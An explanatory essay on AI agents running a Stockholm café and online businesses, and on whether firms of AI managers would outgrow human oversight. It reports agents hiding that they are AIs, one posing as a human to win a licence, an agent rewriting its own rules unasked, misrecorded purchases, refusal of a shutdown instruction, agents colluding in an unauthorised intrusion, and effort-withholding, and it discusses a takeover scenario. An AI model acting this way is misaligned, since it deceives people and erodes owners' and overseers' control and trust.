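Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona, which originally ran on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the baristas, orders the supplies, sets the staff's pay and answers enquiries. People make and serve the coffee. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby helps with the till and with technical problems, though she rarely visits, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

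Mona started with 300,000 kronor, roughly $30,000, and had 18,486 kronor left when Nextgov's reporter visited in June, a loss of 93.8% in under three months. That period began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, so the loss includes setup costs, and most new cafés would also have spent heavily by that point. The later trend in sales is more worrying. *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report carried by Nova News, found that 50 to 80 curious customers came each day in the first weeks. By November the café was recording fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

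According to Luna's post, novelty would bring people into a shop once, but the shop would have to be good to bring them back. The café seems to have attracted customers through novelty and then lost them. Early sales figures from any AI-run business open to the public are likely to make it look better than it is, because some customers are paying to see the experiment.

Many of Mona's mistakes involve the physical world. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on both errors and on the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas display Mona's odder purchases. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a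 Sunday, when the driver had no key and nobody was there to let him in.

Other mistakes came from poor memory and from failing to account for the limits of human staff. Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the baristas. One barista told AFP that the salary was good, but that Mona messaged him throughout the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered a poor salary. Lichtenberg reports that the café did pass an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

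Mona was more open with job applicants than Luna had been. The first line of its advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring. But when it applied for an alcohol licence, Observer reports, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give priority to a human. Luna kept quiet in interviews for a similar reason. Both agents hid that they were AIs to get a better result for the business, and nobody had told them to. More capable models should order fewer useless eggs, but they may also be better at passing for human when that helps the business.

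Before the June visit, Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how another model would run the same café. A barista found the old Mona relaxed and easy to approach, while the new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day Nextgov's reporter tried to buy one, Mona had not ordered any buns for the café. The staff in effect got a new boss without the usual notice or handover. The switch did not obviously help the business, but comparing sales under the two models would not be fair, because they ran the café at different times and the early curiosity was fading anyway.

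### Three online businesses

A business that sells software has no perishable stock or deliveries to manage. Skyfall AI has put the three businesses it acquired under a network of AI agents called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the company originally planned to spend up to $1 million on one small business and double its revenue within six months.

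Steve uses a program that models how a business's customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Before acting, it can simulate its options, such as a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors or a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers. It attaches a forecast to its proposal, later compares the forecast with the result, and revises the program if they differ. It can also rewrite its own instructions and code.

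A separate component, the policy engine, checks each action against a list of rules before it takes effect. According to Skyfall AI, the engine considers the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers, then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it until the owner approves, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 without approval, for instance, and require approval for anything larger. Notification gives the owner less control than a veto, because the action is already under way when the owner hears about it. Some of the rules come from the owner and others are "learnt over time". Skyfall says that the owner keeps control of goals and permissions, which requires the owner to control the learned rules as well.

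The first results are mixed. Stanciuc reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. Another's revenue was still 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, and Steve had managed the third for only a week when the figures came out in November 2026. The second result may be more impressive than the first, because Skyfall says that the business's revenue had been falling for five years and has now stabilised, and that new customers are arriving after a period with none.

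These are the best financial results from any of the trials, but also the hardest to check. Skyfall supplied the figures and keeps the businesses anonymous, though it plans to publish a dashboard for each. It has reported revenue, not profit, so a large advertising budget could account for some of the growth. The starting revenue is not public either, and a business earning $1,000 a month can double more easily than one earning $100,000. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. A new owner with fresh money might also have revived a neglected product under human management.

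Skyfall describes only one failure, which was organisational. During a website update, an agent responsible for growth and an engineering agent kept passing the job back and forth. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change, and neither took responsibility. Steve then changed how the company was organised, without anyone asking it to, by altering its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. The remedy in Project Vend was also a procedure.

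Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups for Steve to run. According to its announcement, a human owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions, so the company's claim in the same announcement that Steve will run the startups "completely autonomously" is inaccurate.

### Telling a bad manager from a bad business

Some failures recur across different models and businesses, which suggests that the models themselves are the cause. The clearest example is that the agents give way too easily. Claudius gave discounts, Seymour Cash approved refunds and Luna overlooked late arrivals. All three ran on Claude models, however, and etailment reports that more ruthless models have made more money in Andon Labs' tests. The leniency may reflect one developer's training more than a general trait of AI managers, and removing it could make a manager more profitable but worse to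 work for.

Agents struggle just as often to keep track of several things at once, which is largely what a manager's job involves. Lichtenberg describes a further trial in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. It recognized that a letter on hotel letterhead was forged and refused to buy firearms, but it could not keep up with the number of simultaneous requests. It lost several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

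(Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The journalist was a customer with no authority to close the business, so this says little about whether it would have obeyed its owner.)

It is harder to tell whether bad memory is the fault of the model or its tools. Luna's attendance policy was still in storage, and Luna found it as soon as someone told it to look. A system that checked arrival times against the policy every Friday would not have needed a better model. Project Vend's checklists, its display of purchase prices and Skyfall's coordinating agent are fixes of this kind. They suggest that a fair amount of what looks like poor judgement comes from putting a capable model into a badly organised job. Such fixes are limited because someone has to foresee each problem before writing a procedure for it, and nobody foresaw the problem with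 the onions.

Petersson told Fortune that the simpler the operation, the better the AI does, and the results fit. The vending business became profitable after a poor start, Skyfall's software businesses have at least stabilised, and the shop and café are losing money. But the simpler businesses also had other advantages. The vending machines stand in offices full of people who like AI, and Skyfall's businesses came with existing customers. The shop and café started with no customers and had to pay for premises and staff. The comparison would be cleaner if Andon Labs gave an agent an established café with steady trade.

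The experimenters' aims also affect the figures. Andon Labs says it wants to measure how much autonomy an AI system can responsibly hold, not to own a chain of AI-run stores. Ynet reports that the company designed its oversight to let Luna show what it could do rather than to correct it along the way. An owner who cared mainly about profit would have intervened over the $48 book or the missing cinnamon buns. A business that supervised the same AI more closely would therefore probably lose less, but it would also be further from an autonomous corporation.

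### How much the AI decided

Andon Market and the café come closest to the definition of an AI-run company. Their agents acted alone on most daily matters, spent money, chose staff and had considerable influence over what the business would be like. But people chose the city, the premises and the type of business, and Andon Labs decides which model manages them. Project Vend let Claudius set prices freely, but a person checked every purchase. Skyfall's businesses are difficult to classify because the AI's autonomy depends on the limits the owner sets. Steve is a supervised assistant in all but routine matters if its refund limit is $30, but it would be running the company if the limit were $30,000.

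None of the four has an agent that can sell the business, close it or change its purpose. The table shows how far each business delegates decisions to AI, using the steps from the grid of delegation. "People decide" marks decisions in which the AI had no established role.

| Trial | Daily operations | Staff and money | Strategy | Purpose and existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Vend** | AI acts alone on prices and stock | AI buys after approval; it may not hire people | AI chooses the product range; people choose the sites | People decide |
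| **Andon Market** | AI acts alone | AI spends and hires with little interference; dismissal needs approval | AI acts alone on brand and range; people chose the trade and the premises | People decide |
| **Andon Café** | AI acts alone | AI hires and sets pay unless vetoed | AI acts alone on what to offer; people chose the trade and the city | People decide |
| **Skyfall AI's businesses** | AI acts alone within the owner's limits | AI acts alone on small sums and after approval on larger ones | AI proposes; the owner sets the direction and approves major decisions | People decide |

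## Why a company of AI managers might outperform one run by people

Most of the AI managers tried so far ran a small business mostly alone, and several lost money. The argument that they could eventually beat human managers depends more on what a company could do with thousands of copies of an agent than on how clever one agent is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do basically any job a person can, and asks how a company staffed entirely by such AI would differ from Google. He gives himself a 25% chance of being roughly right.

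Google cannot hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers, but it could run a million copies of an equally good AI engineer and spread the training cost over all of them. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" could absorb what each copy learned and pass it on to the rest. Patel argues that because the managers would all be copies, they would all work only for the company's profit.

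### What holds a human company back

In 1931 a student named Ronald Coase toured Ford and General Motors plants in America to find out why companies exist when people could buy whatever work they need in a market. His answer, published in 1937 and retold in IMD's *Coase vs. Claude and The Future of the Firm* (2026), was that markets are expensive to use. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. A company therefore grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

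Economists have offered many reasons why a company's internal costs rise as it grows. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed this to intent being lost between layers of management. He drew on experiments in which people passed a drawing along a chain, each copying the previous copy. After eighteen copies, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Instructions degrade in the same way as they pass down a hierarchy, as do reports passing up it. If a fraction *a* of a manager's intent survives each layer, then *aᵏ* survives *k* layers.

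The table applies this to a company with 200,000 staff. The survival rates are illustrative.

| Reports per manager | Layers of managers | Managers needed | Intent reaching the staff if 90% survives each layer | The same if 99% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | about 28,600 | 53% | 94% |
| 60 | 3 | about 3,400 | 73% | 97% |

Williamson treats the surviving fraction as the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims. On that reading, a company with six layers pays 200,000 people but gets the useful work of about 106,000. With three layers, it gets the useful work of about 146,000 and saves the pay of about 25,000 managers.

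Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) explain in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that a manager with more subordinates has less time for each, so more goes wrong within each layer. In the example, three layers with 81% survival per layer do no better than six with 90%. A person with 60 reports might well do that badly, but an AI manager might not if it can read everything its reports produce.

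The last column suggests that clear communication matters more than wide oversight, since six layers at 99% do much better than three at 90%. Patel's scenario could therefore keep all 30,000 of Google's middle-management posts, fill them with AI, and still get most of the benefit, provided that the copies understand each other almost perfectly. Shared goals would not be enough. Williamson noted that control loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, just as the owl in the experiment became a cat without anyone intending to change it.

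### How well copies understand each other

Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because future models could exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other. Today's agents mostly communicate in writing, and they often misunderstand each other. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), cites tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because of lost context and faulty checking. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of failures in such systems came from miscoordination, for example when an agent withheld information or did not ask for clarification.

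The team tests date from 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but their ability to coordinate may have improved less. Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers, who have run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, still struggle to get them to divide the work. In training, the agents tend to end up working separately. Noam Brown, one of those researchers, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

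The layers example depends most on the premise that currently has the weakest support, though Patel may still be right about future systems.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Suppose three managers check every contract and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are identical and read the contract in the same way, they all miss the same errors, so the company pays for three checks and still misses 10%.

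Real copies vary somewhat between runs, so they fall between these extremes, but they can be close to the bad one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which two instances of one model worked in sequence. Both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If two agents each failed a tenth of the time independently, both would fail on only about 5% of the missions where at least one did. The second agent worked from the first agent's output, which probably explains some of the overlap, but using a different model reduced it. Project Vend's AI chief executive, which shared a model with the shopkeeper it supervised, had the same problem on a small scale.

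A company could mix models, but their shared errors limit the benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer even when they have no known connection, and that more accurate models share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

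There is some evidence that a different model checks work better than the model that produced it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had produced the material, each in a new session, caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

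Identical copies also cannot make up for each other's weaknesses. Imas and colleagues imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse scores. They measure competence by the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the weaker skill, so each person alone scores only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and scores 5. An AI that scored 4 in both skills would outscore every individual but not the team, however many copies the company ran.

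Patel has an answer to this, since he also proposes copying whole teams of specialists. But the more a company varies its AI staff to cover different skills and avoid shared mistakes, the less it can count on them to understand each other the way he assumes copies would.

### Knowledge that never reaches headquarters

A manager with unlimited attention still has to find out what is going on. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the relevant knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows that one customer always wants peppermint ice cream. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy and by letting headquarters process far more of that data.

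In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies delegated some management decisions to software, which told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a shop manager was responsible for executing the plan, not making it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive a condition that, if met, guarantees that central control creates more value than local control:

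λ > (N / K) × (1 + q × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of local managers, and K is the number of local businesses whose information headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and q is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. For a chain of 100 cafés with q at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if headquarters can process information from only 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process information from all 100. Greater processing power can therefore justify central control even when coordination brings modest gains.

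The formula assumes that local knowledge has already reached headquarters. The AI manager of the Stockholm café had enough processing power, but it ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove, a mistake any barista could have corrected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces, working with their hands and handling rare situations. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves, which seems likely for rare situations but less certain for facts that nobody records.

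### The cost of computing

Patel says that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost pennies, but that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone. Both can be true because a slightly better strategy is worth billions to a company of Google's size. It is worth very little to a boutique, and the AI manager of the San Francisco boutique cost about as much to run as the shop took in.

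A company that removed layers of managers would still have to pay for oversight. If an AI manager reads everything that 60 workers write, the company pays for it to process all of that text. A company with a fixed computing budget also has to choose between running more copies of an AI and letting each one think for longer. Imas and colleagues cite research in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of extending one agent's reasoning. On those figures, the company would often gain more by spending its next dollar on longer reasoning by an existing manager than on another copy.

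### Where the conflict of interest goes

Copies of one manager might well agree with each other without agreeing with the owner. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, copying raises the chance that two managers favour the same project but doesn't change the chance that the owner favours it. Patel himself expects a worse principal-agent problem at the top of the company, between AI managers who know everything about the business and shareholders who know as little as they do now.

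Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an AI system to writing a contract. Nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every situation, so the developer cannot be sure what the resulting agent is trying to achieve. In a human company, a bad instruction has to pass through many managers with different motives, and one of them may object or tell the board, but a company run by copies of one AI system might have no manager who would do so.

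Agents can also coordinate on things their developer never wanted. According to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 found a shared software cache, improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There are also signs that some agents withhold effort, which casts doubt on the hope that AI staff will never shirk.

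### Larger companies or smaller ones

If enough of Patel's premises hold, a company of AI managers could grow well beyond the size at which a human company becomes unwieldy. Patel therefore expects firms to become much larger, but not necessarily to merge into one. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's idea that internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A company that grew too large could drift away from what its customers want without its managers noticing.

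Hadfield and Koh also suspect that AI-run firms would be larger. They think many obstacles to growth are specific to people, who can pass on only so much information in a day and mostly dislike work. AI agents would generate data as they worked, and the company could use it to improve every copy. Skills learned in one industry might carry over to others, so a firm could expand into markets that now have little to do with each other.

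But AI could make markets cheaper to use as well. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that most of the work of using a market is learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. AI agents, they write, may come to do all of this at very low cost. They predict large shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy from others, but they don't predict that companies will generally shrink.

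Whether a company should do work itself or hire an outside firm depends on which cost AI reduces more. Suppose a company spends $10,000 organising its advertising internally, and finding and supervising an outside agency would cost $12,000. If AI halves the internal cost and cuts the outside cost by three-quarters, they fall to $5,000 and $3,000, and the company should close its advertising department. If AI instead cuts the internal cost by three-quarters and halves the outside cost, they fall to $2,500 and $6,000, and the company should keep the department.

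Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict smaller firms, at least in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly and customers can easily change systems. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such firms. Connecting 20 specialised suppliers directly to one another takes 190 links, but connecting each to a shared standard takes only 20. A company could then consist of little more than a coordinator that buys work from many specialised AI agents. They argue that this arrangement is stable only if the cost of checking a finished task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it.

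Shared blind spots make that condition harder to meet. If the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent run on the same model, the buyer may approve the supplier's errors because it is prone to the same ones. Buying from a firm that uses a different model provides a second opinion that a company run by copies of one model lacks, to the extent that the two models make different errors.

Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, gives another reason to expect small firms. In a franchise, people at head office have much of the unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers the local work. AI that offered the same expertise to everyone would help a café owner leave the chain.

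Imas and colleagues show how both predictions could come true at different times. In their model, better coordination raises the size at which a firm is most productive per worker, while greater competence at the work itself leaves that size unchanged. In their worked example, the best size is 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1, where y measures how well the workers coordinate, which gives 6 workers when y is 0.75, 57 when y is 0.97 and 174 when y is 0.99. Once y reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Firms might therefore shrink at first, as AI agents help one human manager get more done, until AI coordinates well enough to pass that threshold and a single giant firm takes over each large market. Small markets could still support firms run by people.

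### What would tell the two predictions apart

How much of its product a company makes itself would be a better guide to its size than its number of employees, because a company with ten employees and a million agents is not small. AI-run companies should buy less from suppliers than human-run rivals in the same trade if the larger-firm prediction is right, and more if the smaller-firm prediction is right. The largest firms' share of sales in each industry would also help, as long as researchers count the AI developers separately, since thousands of tiny companies could all depend on one developer's model.

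A company can also have a single set of owners but spread its decisions across many units. IMD describes how the Chinese appliance maker Haier divided more than 80,000 employees into over 4,000 units that keep their own accounts and make their own key decisions, under a shared brand and balance sheet. If AI ran Haier, shareholders would still own one large firm, but its decisions would be made separately in thousands of small units.

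Klein and Wieczorek propose two tests of their prediction. As the number of suppliers grows, the cost of adding another should stay about the same, and so should the cost of coordination per task. Researchers could test the opposing view in a similar way by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents proportionately larger versions of the same job, with the same computing budget per agent. If output per agent kept rising, companies of AI managers would have little internal reason to stop growing. If it peaked at 100 agents, they would do better to split up or buy from outside suppliers.

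The evidence so far comes mostly from older technology or from firms that people still run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, as large chains spread. The chains used computers to centralise decisions, but they also had buying power and cheap out-of-town sites. Imas and colleagues so far see leaner startups, flatter hierarchies and steady or rising demand for experienced managers, with no large change in market structure. Their model predicts roughly this pattern for AI that is good at individual tasks but still poor at coordinating.

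## Whether competition would push firms to remove human managers

AI-run companies could outperform their rivals and still be rare, if most owners preferred to keep people in charge. According to the competition argument, those preferences would not matter for long. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems come to make management decisions about as well as people do, and far more cheaply.
2. Asking a person to approve those decisions costs money and time.
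3. Firms that keep paying for human approval lose business to firms that stop.
4. Nothing else, such as the law, customers or the managers themselves, holds the process up.

If all four claims are true, no person in the surviving firms will have real authority over management. Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario, in which a network of automated companies escapes human control, depends on similar reasoning. The claim that cautious firms lose business has the least evidence so far. The case for removing people is also much stronger for some decisions than for others.

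### When human approval pays for itself

Suppose an AI manager gets a decision wrong with probability p, and each wrong decision costs the firm L. Without human approval, the firm expects to lose p × L per decision. A reviewer who catches a share r of the errors cuts that loss to (1 − r) × p × L, but costs c, which includes both the reviewer's time and the delay. Review therefore pays when

r × p × L > c

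Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $1,000, reviewing pays for itself only when the AI is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. If an error costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.0025%, or one decision in 40,000. The examples in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Review pays if the AI errs more often than | The same if the firm bears a tenth of the cost |
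|---|---|---|---|
| A refund | $100 | 25% | Never |
| A week's stock order | $1,000 | 2.5% | 25% |
| An advertising campaign | $100,000 | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| A large contract | $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.025% |

A proper review of a large contract would cost far more than $20. If it cost $2,000, the threshold in the last row would rise from 0.0025% to 0.25%, still a tenth of the threshold for the stock order.

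Firms delegate small, frequent decisions to AI first because little is at stake in each and because they can find out how often the AI gets them wrong. About 120 stock orders in a row without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2.5%. Showing that the error rate on large contracts is below 0.0025% would take about 120,000 contracts in a row without an error. No firm signs that many, and some bad contracts go unnoticed for years. A cautious firm could therefore keep a person in charge of its largest decisions long after the AI had become better at them, because it could not tell that the AI was better.

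Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer blocks 5% of the AI's good stock orders, and each blocked order costs the firm $200, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%.

A second AI system may compete more directly with the human reviewer than the first does. In Song's test, two AI reviews using models from different developers caught 56.7% of planted errors. If a firm first ran a check that caught the same share, a human reviewer would have only 43.3% of the errors left to find, and the threshold for the stock order would rise to 5.8%. That assumes the reviewer still catches 80% of the remaining errors, which is generous because errors that two models miss are probably harder to catch.

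However, the formula treats every error as a separate event. An AI manager that misprices one product may misprice thousands for the same reason, so spotting one error can prevent many others. A firm can get much of this benefit by checking a random sample. If each review costs $20, reviewing one decision in a hundred adds an average of only 20 cents per decision. Sampling would keep some people employed as inspectors, but the AI would act alone on the other 99 out of every hundred decisions.

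L also counts only the firm's own losses. If an AI manager wrongly dismisses someone, the worker bears most of the loss. The last column of the table assumes that other people bear nine-tenths of the loss. For a $1 million error, the firm stops reviewing once the AI's error rate falls below 0.025%, although the benefit to society would justify the cost of review until the rate fell below 0.0025%. Between those two rates, the firm reviews too little even if its managers calculate correctly. Liability rules can narrow the gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

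### How good the decisions are

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a firm can hand over the decisions AI already makes well enough without replacing a whole employee at once.

The best evidence from a working company concerns job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The experiment covered about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter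 then reviewed the interview and the applicant's standardised test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Among all applicants, those assigned to the AI were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. The extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker candidates. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay at least a month. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers were no less productive.

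The revision attributes the gain largely to consistency. When many recruiters conduct the same interview, each does it a little differently, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI varied less but still responded to what each applicant told it. Consistency helped in this task, but a company of identical managers risks repeating the same mistake everywhere.

The experiment tested an AI system that gathered information for hiring decisions, which human recruiters still made. The jobs were also unusually well suited to AI. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, told Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI in its current form probably works best for high-volume, structured roles. The competition argument depends on whether an AI system could have chosen the staff as well as the recruiters did, which remains an open question.

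### Cheaper AI and slower approval

Plenty of evidence shows that AI is getting cheaper. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about 3.2-fold on a harder set. Businesses are paying less too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% in the five or six weeks after 1 August 2026.

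The review formula does not include the price of AI, however, so a firm that pays a thirteenth as much for its AI manager has just as much reason to check the manager's decisions as before. Cheap AI puts pressure on human approval less directly, by increasing the number of decisions waiting for it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If one firm's agents increased their proposals at that rate and its reviewers worked no faster, reviewers who could check every proposal at the start would be checking about 5% of them two years later.

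Something like this happened in the interview experiment, where Jabarian and Henkel timed the process for remote applicants who went on to start a job. The AI interviewed applicants a median of 0.32 days after they applied, compared with 0.51 days for human recruiters. But the decision then took a median of 6.69 days after an AI interview, compared with 2.58 days after a human one. Getting from application to first day at work took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though the difference could just about be due to chance.

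A recruiter can decide right after interviewing an applicant, but has to find time to review an interview conducted by an AI. PSG could shorten the wait by moving recruiters from interviewing to reviewing, or by letting the AI decide. Either would work, so a bottleneck at the approval stage does not by itself force a firm to remove human approval.

The savings in the experiment were also modest. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier. At the lowest AI price, a firm would need 8,475 interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up fee. At the highest, it would never recover the fee. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, the AI is cheaper at every price they consider. The pressure to replace people should therefore be strongest where managers are expensive.

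### Whether cautious firms lose business

If requiring human approval already put firms at a serious disadvantage, the firms that delegate most to AI should be pulling ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

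Few of these agents are likely to be managers. They are most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and even in IT only 12% of respondents report using them at scale. There is also little sign of a financial advantage. The share of respondents crediting AI with any contribution to operating profit was 37%, about the same as the year before. One in five said the running costs of AI had limited their company's use of it. Michael Chui, one of the survey's co-authors, explains that companies' use of AI has grown faster than its unit price has fallen.

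About 6% of respondents attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Their companies are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business, and are also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output. The competition argument implies roughly the opposite, that firms without such checks would do best. But the group has only 92 respondents, who judged their own success, and companies that use more AI may simply need more rules about it.

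Another reason the survey is weak evidence against the argument is that almost no company has removed human approval from its main decisions. Firms that still require it have had few such rivals to lose business to, so the argument can't be properly tested until there are more of them.

How much a cautious firm would then suffer depends on its profit margin. A company with $1 billion in sales that reviews a million decisions a year at $20 each spends $20 million on approval, or 2% of its sales. A supermarket chain with a 3% margin could increase its profit by two-thirds by ending these reviews, and a rival that ended them could undercut it on price. A software company with a 30% margin could keep reviewing for years. The argument is therefore most plausible for businesses that have thin margins and make many small decisions.

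Forecasts of rapid change have also been wrong recently. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%.

### Thinner management at Meta and Block

Some executives are already reorganising in response to this kind of pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg was building an AI agent to help him run Meta. The agent was still in development and fetched answers that he would otherwise have had to get through layers of staff, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Builds An AI Agent CEO To Help Him Run Meta* (2026) links the project to Meta's efforts to flatten its structure and compete with leaner firms built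 around AI.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent makes decisions, although headlines called it an "AI CEO". It does part of the job of the managers between Zuckerberg and the people who know the answers. Meta could remove several layers of management this way and still have people make every decision.

Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, wants to go further. Weeks after cutting the company's staff by 40%, he published an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia (Munis, 2026). It argues that companies have layers of managers mainly to carry information up and down, because one person can supervise only a few others. Block's staff work remotely, so their plans, discussions and code already exist as records. An AI system would use these records to keep an up-to-date picture of what everyone is doing,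 which employees would consult instead of a manager.

Block would then have three kinds of job. Specialists would build and operate the systems, and "player-coaches" would train colleagues while doing similar work themselves. Others would each spend perhaps 90 days in charge of one problem, such as the loss of a certain type of customer, with authority to draw on other teams. Permanent middle managers would disappear. People would still make decisions that involve ethics, unfamiliar situations or very high stakes.

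That last limit may leave humans with less control than it appears to. In one of Dorsey and Botha's examples, the system detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash, puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it before the owner has thought of borrowing. No single loan is high-stakes, so under the review formula nobody should check it. But together the loans amount to Block's lending policy, which means a firm that sorts decisions by size alone could delegate its strategy without ever deciding to. If the system were wrong about how restaurants fare in a recession, thousands of loans could fail at once.

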